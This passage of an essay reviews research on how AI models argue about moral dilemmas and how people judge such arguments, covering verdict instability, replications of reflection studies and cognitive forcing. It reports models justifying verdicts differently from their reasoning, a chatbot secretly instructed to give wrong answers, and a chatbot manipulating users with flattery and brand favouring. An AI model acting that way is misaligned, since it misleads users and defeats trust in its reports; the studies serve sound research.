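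Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. This could be chance, because the models also gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of posts when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts.

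In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models initially found nobody at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Although his actions were the same, three models now blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". The models may have treated his self-assurance as evidence about his character, but each explanation presented the new verdict as a judgment on his conduct.

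The models' tone gave readers little warning of this instability. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted confident words such as "clearly" in the explanations and subtracted doubtful ones such as "perhaps". When a post was changed to the third person, the score rose by an average of 0.082 per 100 words, or about one more confident word, or one fewer doubtful one, in every 1,200. Few readers would notice such a small change, but the explanations did not become more hesitant on average. This average includes explanations whose verdict stayed the same, so it does not show how the tone changed when the verdict flipped.

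Some of the flips may be defensible. The changes in point of view also removed the forum's own vocabulary, so the models may have stopped applying its customs, and a different narrator can change how intentions come across. The four models date from 2025 or earlier. The pattern is still worrying for moral advice because verdicts were least stable in the hardest cases. Across all the edits to the posts, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party.

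A verdict that changes when the facts stay the same is a reason to doubt the argument for it. A stable verdict is weaker evidence that the argument is good, because the small Gemma model became more stable without judging better.

### Naming the considerations and weighing them

Models are more reliable at identifying what matters in a case. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features. They then added distractions, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. The number of features listed often changed, but the meaning of the lists stayed much the same. A longer list may therefore just divide the same points more finely.

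This result comes from an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and such measures can miss moral distinctions. The comparison also could not show that the features were the right ones. For that, Kilov and colleagues relied on earlier studies of how models handle cases without distractions.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, by Zhu and Lazar, compares models with philosophers. It reanalyses MoReBench, a test by Chiu and colleagues (2025). Models write open-ended analyses of dilemmas, and an AI judge marks them against philosophers' criteria. Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers had a different task, which was to list what a good answer should contain, and that no single answer can include everything.

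When the models also had to list relevant considerations, three leading models included 83–89% of the philosophers' considerations. Four small models included almost as many, at 81–86%. Their open-ended answers, however, scored only 54–58%, compared with 68–72% for the leading models, so being able to list the right considerations evidently does not guarantee a good answer.

Across 100 cases, 11 models also produced 5,748 criteria that were missing from the philosophers' lists, while the philosophers' lists had 2,542 that were missing from the models' lists. Of the models' additional criteria, 597 required a balanced framing of the dilemma, which an answer can provide without better reasons. But 816 required a connection between the reasoning and the conclusion, which the laptop argument lacks. Models can therefore state the standard that such an argument fails to meet, though meeting it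 is harder.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. After AI models reworded 44% of them to be more general, the average score for open-ended answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models reason better than people thought. But the reworded criteria may be so easy to meet that they don't separate good reasoning from adequate reasoning.

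An answer can name the relevant considerations without weighing them. Suppose two answers about the laptops both mention consent, privacy, the company's security and the friends who wrote to employees, but one concludes that the manager may read everything and the other that the manager may read only messages connected with a suspected fraud. Both would get full marks on a checklist that covers only whether each consideration is mentioned. Weighing the considerations requires explaining how far the consent extends, how serious the threat to security is and whether the company could deal with it less intrusively, and then basing the recommendation on that comparison.

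Zhu and Lazar distinguish four abilities: identifying relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations and recommending an action that fits the result. They believe their findings are evidence of the first three and partial evidence of the last, but concede that a checklist cannot test whether a recommendation is consistent with the argument for it. The evidence for sound weighing also seems weaker than they suggest, because an answer can meet a criterion by discussing a conflict even if it resolves the conflict poorly.

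Their results count against the idea that polished AI arguments usually lack substance. A reader who sees several relevant considerations in an answer can reasonably infer that the model has identified much of what matters, but still has to check the reasoning from those considerations to the verdict.

### Which arguments survive questioning

Henselmans and colleagues examined that step with critical questions taken from Douglas Walton and two co-authors. Walton and his co-authors catalogued common types of argument, such as arguments from consequences or from an established rule, and listed questions that challenge each type. An AI judge identified the type of argument and adapted the matching questions to the dilemma.

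Someone could ask of the laptop argument whether the accepted policy covered private messages at all. The model could defend its claim by citing a clause that covers them. If there was no such clause, it might reply that the policy "may cover messages about work". This narrower claim is more plausible, but it no longer supports reading everything.

Overall, 18.2% of the defences failed at least one test, but the rate ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3.3 failed 50.6% of the time, partly because its answers often didn't follow the required format. Claude and GPT-5.4 were also the two judges, although GPT-5.4 rated Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did.

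Strong and weak defences were about the same length. The median was 738 words for those with the lowest scores for sufficient grounds and 767 for those with the highest. Hedging was more common in the weakest defences, where words such as "might" and "perhaps" appeared 1.34 times per 100 words, compared with 0.88 in the others. Phrases of personal doubt, such as "I think" or "unclear", appeared in 27.1% of the weakest defences and 18.7% of the others.

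In this study, a confident tone did go with higher scores, which is the best evidence here that one feature of polish still tracks quality. But the scoring may have helped create the association. Most failures for insufficient grounds arose when a model narrowed a claim, which usually requires a hedge and may be justified. AI judges may also share human raters' dislike of hedges. And because the hedges came in answers to critical questions, the result does not show whether the tone of a first, unchallenged answer is a good guide to its quality.

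Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning that models produced before reaching a verdict with the justification they then gave the reader. For all eight models with usable reasoning, the reasoning was slightly easier to defend than the justification. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.027 higher for sufficient grounds and 0.035 higher for acceptable premises. Each model used a different type of argument in its justification in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% in the reasoning to 16% in the justifications. In the laptop case, for instance, a model might base its verdict on what employees value but justify it to the manager on the grounds that reading the messages would do no harm.

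The comparison slightly favours the reasoning, because a model defending its reasoning could also see the final answer, while a model defending its justification could see only the answer. For Claude and Gemini, the judges also had only a summary of the reasoning. But there was no sign that turning the reasoning into a presentable answer made the argument easier to defend.

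## Whether time to think helps people tell weak moral arguments from strong ones

Polished writing is a poor guide to the quality of an AI's moral argument, so readers have to examine the reasons. The obvious advice is to take more time. Mercier and Sperber would expect this to help, while Haidt would expect it to change little. For about ten years, the best-known experiment on the question suggested that extra time helps.

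### Two minutes with a defence of incest

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tested whether time to think helps people tell weak moral arguments from strong ones. They used Haidt's story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once. The 142 participants, from a study pool at Harvard, read the story and then one argument, designed to be either strong or weak, that the siblings' behaviour was morally acceptable. Some participants rated the behaviour immediately, while others had two minutes to think first.

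The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had time to think. This pattern is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another:

interaction = (strong − weak, after two minutes) − (strong − weak, at once)

where "strong" and "weak" are the average ratings of the siblings' behaviour by people who read each argument.

A two-minute delay might let disgust fade, which would raise ratings equally for both arguments and produce no interaction between delay and argument strength. A positive interaction suggests instead that people respond to the quality of the reasons when they have time to reflect, but react to the story when they answer at once. In signal detection terms, fading disgust would resemble a change in threshold, and a wider gap between ratings for the two arguments would resemble higher sensitivity. The comparison is loose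 because participants rated the siblings' behavior, not the quality of the argument.

Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, a Czech report on an attempt to repeat the experiment, give the size of the original interaction as a partial η² of 0.04 and call it small. Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that the interaction explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain. With four groups of equal size, it converts to

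interaction / SD = 4 × √[η² / (1 − η²)]

where SD is the typical spread of ratings within a group. An η² of 0.04 gives 0.82. If the quality of the argument made no difference to people who answered at once, the strong argument was therefore ahead by about four-fifths of a standard deviation after two minutes, which is a lot for a short pause. But a sample of 142 leaves a wide margin of error. The rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.5, so the true effect could have been far smaller.

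### Two Czech replications

Herec and colleagues repeated the experiment with 347 Czech and Slovak students at Masaryk University in Brno, using translations of the original story and arguments. They preregistered the study and aimed for a sample with a 90% chance of detecting an interaction three-quarters of the original effect size (η²). Students answered on their phones after lectures, with at least one empty seat between them. They rated the behaviour from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable").

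| Time to think | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The interaction between argument strength and time to think was −0.01 points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.62. The upper end is about 0.4 standard deviations, half the original estimate. Neither factor had a significant effect on its own.

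*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which takes its title from the original paper, reports this study and another on 717 Czech students. The researchers again found no interaction, although the sample was large enough that they would probably have detected one even if it were half the size of the original. The strong argument made the behaviour seem only very slightly more acceptable than the weak one did, and the difference was no greater among students who had time to think. The researchers conclude that the interaction either does not exist or depends on the setting or the sample.

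In their report on the first replication, Herec and colleagues suspect that the original result depended on its sample. The Czech students condemned the siblings much more strongly than the Americans had, with 121 of the 347 giving the lowest possible rating and another 105 the next lowest. Herec and colleagues suggest that these students were less liberal, and that people with firm views are hard to persuade. They also consider whether the Harvard volunteers were more intelligent, and whether students in a lecture hall were afraid to be seen excusing incest.

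These explanations are guesses, since the researchers did not measure political views or intelligence and so could not test them. The ratings were also low, which left plenty of room for a strong argument to raise them. Chance in a small sample is a simpler explanation, though it cannot account for the difference in how harshly the two groups judged the siblings.

### What the two-minute pause could not show

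Unlike the experiments on AI advice, this design has the advantage of comparing better and worse arguments for the same verdict. But a weak argument need not have a hidden flaw. Paxton and colleagues did not polish either argument to conceal a defect, and a reader can dismiss an obviously weak argument in seconds. On a first reading, a reader might not notice the missing step in the polished laptop argument. Extra time could then matter more, or it could matter less because a reader who has noticed nothing wrong has no reason to use it.

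Both arguments also contradicted what most readers already thought, but the laptop argument supports the conclusion the manager hoped for. Two minutes of thought might lead someone to take an unwelcome argument more seriously without leading them to question a welcome one.

Haidt wrote the story about incest between siblings to rule out harm, but *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* mentions doubts about whether people see such incest as harmless. If the strong argument depended on there being no harm, someone who didn't believe this could reasonably reject it however long they thought about it. Their rating would make them seem insensitive to reasons, even though they rejected the argument because they thought one of its premises was false.

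A pause also does not guarantee reflection. The students who waited could have spent the two minutes going over the argument, dwelling on the story or thinking about something unrelated. Herec and colleagues recommend that future researchers ask people to justify their ratings, which would at least show whether they had used the argument.

### Time before an argument and time after it

In four online experiments with 3,635 people in total, Corral and Rutchick (2023), in *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*, compared pauses at different points. The experiments used the footbridge dilemma and the "switch" version, in which pulling a lever diverts the trolley to a side track where it kills one person instead of five. Most people accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man.

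In the last two experiments, some participants read nine arguments against the usual answer and ticked those they were considering. Some of these participants answered right after reading, some waited two minutes after reading, and some waited two minutes before reading. Others waited without seeing any arguments, and a control group answered without waiting or seeing arguments.

Waiting without arguments did not change people's judgments. In the switch dilemma, the arguments made people less approving of pulling the lever, especially when a pause followed them. In the final experiment, average approval on a seven-point scale was 3.73 with a pause after the arguments, 4.27 with a pause before them and 4.34 with no pause. The first two groups waited equally long, so the difference between them came from having the arguments to think about during the wait. In the footbridge dilemma, where people's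 first reactions are stronger, neither the arguments nor the pauses made a reliable difference in these two experiments.

Corral and Rutchick provide the best evidence that a short pause can increase an argument's influence, but they did not compare strong arguments with weak ones. The pause may have helped people appreciate good reasons, or it may have made them easier to persuade with any argument. If one of the nine arguments had contained a well-hidden flaw, the pause might have made that argument more influential too.

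When people have no arguments to consider, how quickly they answer seems to matter little. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people answered questions on moral values and hypothetical scenarios, either under a time limit or after a forced delay. On the longer questions, the hurried group took 21 seconds on average and the delayed group 49. The two groups' moral judgments did not differ significantly.

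*Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* reports a correlation that bears more directly on how people judge arguments. The students took the Moral Competence Test, in which people rate arguments for and against a decision. The score depends on whether their ratings follow the moral level of the arguments or just their own opinion. Medical students who took longer tended to score higher, but psychology students who took longer did not. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory, since a slow answer can reflect indecision or difficulty as well as deeper thought. The test also ranks arguments by Kohlberg's stages, so an argument can rank high and still be missing a step in its reasoning.

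### Puzzles and hard-to-read print

Researchers have also tried to make people more reflective without giving them extra time. In their first experiment, Paxton and colleagues had some participants work through the puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) before judging moral dilemmas, to try to put them in a more careful frame of mind. Participants who took the test first gave more utilitarian answers, meaning they were more willing to accept harming one person for the sake of a greater good.

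That result has not held up well. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in its atlas of replications, lists failed replications by Cova and colleagues (2018) and Boyce and colleagues (2023). In Boyce and colleagues' study, people who saw the CRT questions first did not give more utilitarian answers. In *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, Gouiran and Cova (2024) cite several more papers, including Pereira's *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene* (2024), as signs that such effects are hard to reproduce. Gouiran and Cova suggest that the methods may not make people reflect at all.

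Even if time to think reliably made people's answers more utilitarian, that would show little about how they judge arguments, because a utilitarian answer can be defended well or badly. Someone could become more willing to sacrifice one person for five and still be just as likely to accept a flawed argument for doing so.

Alter and colleagues (2007) reported that people made fewer mistakes on the CRT when the questions appeared in a hard-to-read font, apparently because the effort of reading made them distrust their first answers. Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined that study with many later attempts and found no benefit overall. So there is little reason to think that a chatbot could protect readers from weak moral arguments by displaying its advice in a hard-to-read font.

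Difficult print may introduce a bias of its own. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement* (Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello, 2016), 62 students judged whether trivia statements shown in strong or faint colours were true, some while remembering a string of eight letters and numbers. Students who were told to judge carefully and had nothing to remember rated the faint statements as truer than the clear ones, the reverse of the usual effect of legibility. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest that these students realised clear print might sway them and overcorrected. Readers who overcorrected for polished prose in the same way would reject sound arguments because they were well written.

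### Instructions to think about reasons

Ng, Luke and Gawronski, in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, gave more direct instructions, asking some people to think about reasons for their answers to 48 short dilemmas and others to rely on their intuitions. The three experiments had 165, 249 and 503 participants, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2025) in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*.

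The dilemmas varied in whether an act's benefits exceeded its costs and whether a moral norm required or forbade it. This let the researchers estimate three influences on people's answers: consequences (C), norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). In their model, consequences decide the answer with probability C. If they do not, norms decide it with probability N, and if neither does, the person opts for inaction with probability I. When a norm forbids an act whose benefits exceed its costs, the chance that someone accepts the act is

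P(accept) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Suppose that sensitivity to consequences (C) is 0.2 and the general preference for inaction (I) is 0.5. If thinking about reasons raises sensitivity to norms (N) from 0.3 to 0.5, acceptance of an action that breaks a norm but has benefits greater than its costs falls from 48% to 40%. These figures are invented, but the direction matches the results. In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms, while its effects on C and I varied from one experiment to the next.

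The third experiment added a group that thought about their intuitions, and this group's sensitivity to norms did not rise in the same way. All three groups took about the same total time, so the change seems to have come from what people thought about, not how long they took. But Kara-Yakoubian notes that the researchers did not control which reasons people considered.

This result fits poorly with Paxton and colleagues' first experiment, in which reflection was supposed to make people more utilitarian. It also concerns the norms people apply to an act, not whether they notice a flaw in someone else's argument. An employee who stops to think about the laptop case may remember that people should not read one another's letters and reject the manager's plan for that reason, without noticing that the chatbot's argument is missing a step.

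### Whether reflective people and philosophers do better

Even if brief reflection has little effect, a lasting habit of it might have more. In *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) compared the CRT scores of 698 Americans with their views on which acts would be wrong even in a society that approved of them. The acts included selling counterfeit concert tickets (which hurts the buyers whatever the local customs), wearing pyjamas to work, and a brother and sister kissing passionately in secret.

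People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) tended to treat only the intrinsically harmful acts as wrong everywhere, while people with lower scores were less selective. Politics, education, age and gender did not fully account for the difference. Royzman and colleagues propose that the CRT partly measures the ability to set aside one's own point of view, which people need to imagine a society with other rules.

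This could mean that reflective people are better at distinguishing harm from broken convention. But whether that makes their moral judgments better depends on whether harmless acts can be wrong, and people disagree about that. Gouiran and Cova suggest instead that reflective people are more lenient in general. They wrote short stories about minor but clear moral violations, so that a complicated situation could not explain a mild verdict. In two studies with 455 and 428 people, the more reflective participants still judged these violations less harshly.

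Leniency also helps explain an odd result that Gouiran and Cova describe from a 2015 study by Royzman and two co-authors. People with higher CRT scores were more likely to say sacrificing one person to save many was permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29). They were no more likely to say it was permissible and required (−0.03 and −0.13), which is the answer a strict utilitarian would give.

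Royzman and colleagues explained this by arguing that reflective people see more sides of a dilemma. Gouiran and Cova object that seeing more sides should sometimes make people stricter. For example, most people think it acceptable to keep a fortune that could save strangers, and considering more sides might make them doubt that. Yet reflective people were even less inclined than others to condemn it. Gouiran and Cova also cite Ward and King (2018), who found that more reflective people were more accepting of harmless violations even when they had to answer quickly. Reflective people's leniency therefore apparently does not come from taking longer over each case.

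Only one result here concerns arguments directly. Marin and colleagues found that people with higher CRT scores gave fallacies lower ratings. These people may be better at spotting flaws, or they may be stricter with every argument. The research on leniency does not settle which, because a reader can be lenient towards people and still be strict towards arguments.

Philosophers are used to reflecting and have years of practice with arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics trolley problems and a choice between public health programmes. They varied the order of the trolley problems and described the same health outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost. Order and wording influenced the philosophers as much as the other academics. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions and descriptions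 of the case, but this did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on these issues were no less affected.

The effect of wording is troubling because the facts stayed the same, as they do when a writer polishes an argument. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people to judge cases rather than arguments. Philosophers may be no steadier than other people when they decide whether to divert a trolley, and still be much better at noticing that accepting a laptop policy isn't the same as agreeing to have one's messages read. Their training deals more directly with finding flaws in arguments than with judging cases.

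### Thinking that serves the verdict

Reflection could also make matters worse if people use it to strengthen a judgment they have already made. Corral and Rutchick found signs of a preference for supporting arguments in their first two experiments. Some participants saw four arguments for the usual answer to a trolley problem and four against it. They ticked an average of 2.12 supporting and 1.63 opposing arguments in the first experiment, and 2.00 and 1.57 in the second.

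Prior beliefs also affect how good an argument seems. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, set out to replicate and extend work by Deans-Browne and Singmann, who found that beliefs influenced people's ratings of everyday arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. If beliefs shape the first reading, further thought may just supply better-sounding reasons for the same conclusion. A manager might use two minutes to remember that the company owns the laptops, that security matters and that honest staff have nothing to hide. None of these thoughts connects the policy to consent, but together they could make the missing connection easier to ignore.

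Some evidence suggests that reflection can strengthen a first reaction. According to Corral and Rutchick, people who reflected in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were slightly more opposed to pushing the man off the footbridge than people who did not. But in Corral and Rutchick's own study, participants who read only arguments for the usual answer did not become more extreme, and neither did those who waited two minutes with no arguments to read. Corral and Rutchick suggest that people think of the familiar arguments anyway, so reading them adds nothing. On this evidence, extra time more often leaves a judgment unchanged than strengthens it.

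A change of mind also doesn't show that someone has found a better reason. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* describes a study in which people judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Those who changed their answers between the first and second occasions were more likely than others to change them again by the third, which one would not expect if a good reason had convinced them. CRT scores did not predict who changed. Some participants said they had thought more about a scenario or discussed it with others, but they accounted for only a small proportion of the changes. A reader who accepts the laptop argument one day and rejects it the next may have found the flaw, or may just be wavering.

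### Reading to judge whether something is true

Research on repetition suggests that a reader's purpose can matter more than extra time. Bell and colleagues studied the truth effect using claims about invented products, such as one that the nutrients in a company's product reduce tiredness. In one experiment, 527 people read 60 claims, did some arithmetic and then rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones. The familiar claims seemed truer. In the other, 519 people also rated the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and the familiar claims later seemed no truer than the new ones.

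Both experiments showed each claim for at least five seconds, but the people who rated the claims may have looked at them for longer. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to read or to judge, because these were separate experiments. But Bell and colleagues cite three earlier papers that found the same thing.

One explanation is that people who judge a claim store their verdict with it. When they see the claim again, they can sometimes remember that verdict instead of relying on how familiar the claim feels. Consistent with this, people who had judged the claims later gave slightly lower ratings to those that had carried an advertising label. Among people who had only read the claims, the label made no significant difference. The protection may not last. In an earlier study by Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), the truth effect returned when people waited a week before the final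 ratings.

Garcia-Marques and colleagues found that trying to be careful also helps when people judge statements. In their experiment on repetition, 113 students heard a list of statements and later judged a mix of old and new ones. The researchers told some students to give their first impressions and others to be careful and accurate, and half of each group had to remember a string of letters and numbers. The careful students with nothing to remember called 71% of the repeated statements true and 46% of the new ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. The gap was between 34 and 40 points in the other three groups, including the students who were told to be careful but had a string to remember.

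In the experiment with coloured print, students who were holding the string in mind took about nine seconds per statement, whether or not they were trying to be careful. Students who gave first impressions with nothing to remember took about five. Clear print influenced all three groups similarly, so the extra seconds did not remove the bias. The careful students with nothing to remember were the slowest, at nearly 11 seconds, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of trying to be careful from the effect of taking longer. Each group also had only about 15 people.

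None of these experiments shows that trying to be careful makes people more accurate. Bell and colleagues used products that did not exist, and Garcia-Marques and colleagues kept no record of which statements were true. The advantage of familiar claims disappeared or shrank, but for trivia that advantage seems to come mainly from a lower threshold for judging a claim true, so people's ability to tell true claims from false ones may not have changed.

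Reading for truth may also be the wrong aim for some flawed arguments. In the polished laptop answer, a reader checking each sentence for truth can confirm that staff accepted the policy and that the Latin is correct. The reader could also catch the flaw in the claim that consent "plainly extends" to private messages, but only by asking what would make that claim true. When the flaw is in the inference from one sentence to the next, checking each sentence separately will not reveal it, and it is more useful to ask whether each sentence gives enough reason to accept the next.

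A general request to judge reasons well may be too vague to get readers to ask that question. Marin and colleagues made such a request, and their participants still favoured fallacious arguments for their own side.

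## Whether forced checks, rewards and feedback work better than time alone

Besides giving people time to think, researchers can pay them for right answers, tell them when they have made a mistake, or build an interface that makes them think before they accept an AI's answer. Most experiments on these measures use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often people accept a wrong one.

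### Adopting the AI's answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. In the first, 359 people worked on seven puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, and about two-thirds of them could choose to consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

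People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. When they consulted it, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

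The word "surrender" slightly overstates these results, because someone who adopts a wrong answer may have tried to check it and failed. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts surrender with using a calculator, which does one task while the person still directs the reasoning.

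The second experiment gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle and others unlimited time. In the third, some people earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. If each answer from the chatbot counts as advice to accept or reject, the published averages give rough values for sensitivity (d′) and acceptance bias (c):

| Condition | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | d′ | c |
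|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Unlimited time | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Unlimited time helped people solve puzzles on their own. Without the chatbot, 46.9% of people with unlimited time solved a puzzle, compared with 32.6% of those with a time limit. The lower figure may partly reflect people who ran out of time, since those puzzles counted as wrong. But unlimited time did not make people more likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answers, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that it made them more selective about which answers they accepted.

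Payment and feedback worked better. People rejected about twice as many wrong answers and adopted slightly more right ones, so they became more discerning as well as a little stricter. Because people received payment and feedback together, it is unclear which made the difference. The chatbot's wrong answers still did harm even with payment and feedback, as people solved only 45.5% of the puzzles it got wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they did without it.

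These puzzles are also easy to check. Doubling once confirms the answer to the sun tea puzzle, for example. A manager with a strong incentive to judge the laptop argument correctly can't check it with a calculation, but could read the policy to see what it covers.

In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting the chatbot's wrong answers. People who enjoyed thinking also resisted them better, but apparently because they consulted the chatbot less. Once they had consulted it, they were not reliably more likely to reject a wrong answer. People who trusted AI consulted it more and adopted more of its wrong answers. In the second experiment, trust was the only one of these traits that predicted whether people followed the chatbot after consulting it.

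### Feedback and the adviser's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback without payment in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record, and the fifth tested how that record affected participants.

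The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive either feedback after each answer or no feedback. The adviser was a language model that argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had given. On average, students were 95% sure of these answers. Some students saw a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

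| Adviser's earlier record | Conversation, with feedback | Hint, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 25% | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 6% | 48% | 16% |

Students who received feedback trusted the adviser that had been right much more than the one that had been wrong, but the adviser's record made no significant difference when students received no feedback. The always-wrong adviser even persuaded more students in conversation (48% versus 38%), though that gap could be due to chance.

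But feedback also had a drawback. Of the students who had learned that their adviser was reliable, 67% then abandoned a correct answer on its advice. Feedback taught them whom to trust but didn't help them judge the argument in front of them. Readers who come to trust a chatbot on questions they can check could likewise keep trusting it when it gives a flawed moral argument.

People were easier to persuade when they were unsure. The second experiment gave no feedback and ended with a question that participants had been least sure about. The always-wrong adviser persuaded 89% of them and the always-right one 90%, even though they rated the always-right adviser as making fewer errors (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). In the first experiment, where people received feedback, 61% still followed the always-wrong adviser on such a question.

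Jones and colleagues combined the experiments to estimate how much easier it was for a language model to persuade people of a true answer than a false one. The advantage was only about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer, but about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Most of this advantage came from people who were confidently right and so resisted the false answer. But confidence was a poor guide for the participants themselves, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

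The comparison with hints also helps show whether people respond only to the verdict. In the third experiment as a whole, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints persuaded 17%. But in the footbridge experiment, ChatGPT's advice was no more influential with an argument than without one. Perhaps a recommendation alone is enough to sway people who are torn over a dilemma, but people who are sure of their answer need more than a contradiction to abandon it. The conversations added confident prose and replies to objections as well as reasons, so their greater effect does not show that the quality of the reasons mattered.

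### Why moral advice lacks this protection

Feedback protects people from flawed arguments only if someone supplies the right answer. For example, a chatbot might argue that a manager may read staff messages because the staff consented when they accepted the laptop policy. If the manager reads them, the staff may complain or may never find out, but neither outcome shows whether accepting the policy amounted to consent. A chatbot could give the manager flawed arguments for years without building up a record of errors.

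Jones and colleagues note that people often get no decisive feedback on interpersonal matters. They think it is unclear whether their results extend to ethics, where people may hold strong views that matter to their identity, which could make them harder to persuade. But someone who asks a chatbot about a difficult dilemma is probably unsure, and unsure participants were the easiest to persuade.

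Feedback on reasoning is easier to give than feedback on verdicts. A teacher may be unable to prove that reading the messages is wrong, but can point out that "agreed" has changed its meaning. Readers could practise on arguments with known defects and learn after each one whether they found them. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that this feedback should be about the argument, since feedback about the adviser mainly changes how much people trust the adviser.

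### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing can be used even when no one knows the correct answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments. An interface can require users to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, delay the AI's answer, or make users state why the AI's answer may be wrong.

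Answering first would give the manager a judgment to compare with the chatbot's, while a delay would provide time but no particular task. Having to state why the chatbot may be wrong would direct the manager's attention to the argument, but the interface would accept any objection, even a poor one.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing with AI advice. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), forcing reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

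Ghosh and colleagues compared newer designs on a task closer to judging an argument. They showed 214 people an AI's plan for each of five writing tasks, with a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated whether the work was ready to use, completed any check assigned to them and then rated it again. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

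People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who considered what might change accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who did no check. Doing both checks brought no clear benefit. Participants still thought considering what might change was more helpful, so people may misjudge which check helps them catch errors.

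Even the ranking of the groups is uncertain. The group that looked for assumptions ranked first on the raw averages, but when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, it was the least accurate. Its odds of correct feedback were less than half those of people without a check. The experiment therefore gives no firm reason to prefer a check for hidden assumptions, although that check seems best suited to finding a missing step.

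*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings work better when people must respond to them in writing. 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. Without any intervention, they followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. When a separate program monitored the conversation and warned them as a tactic appeared, they followed 53.7%. When they also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure.

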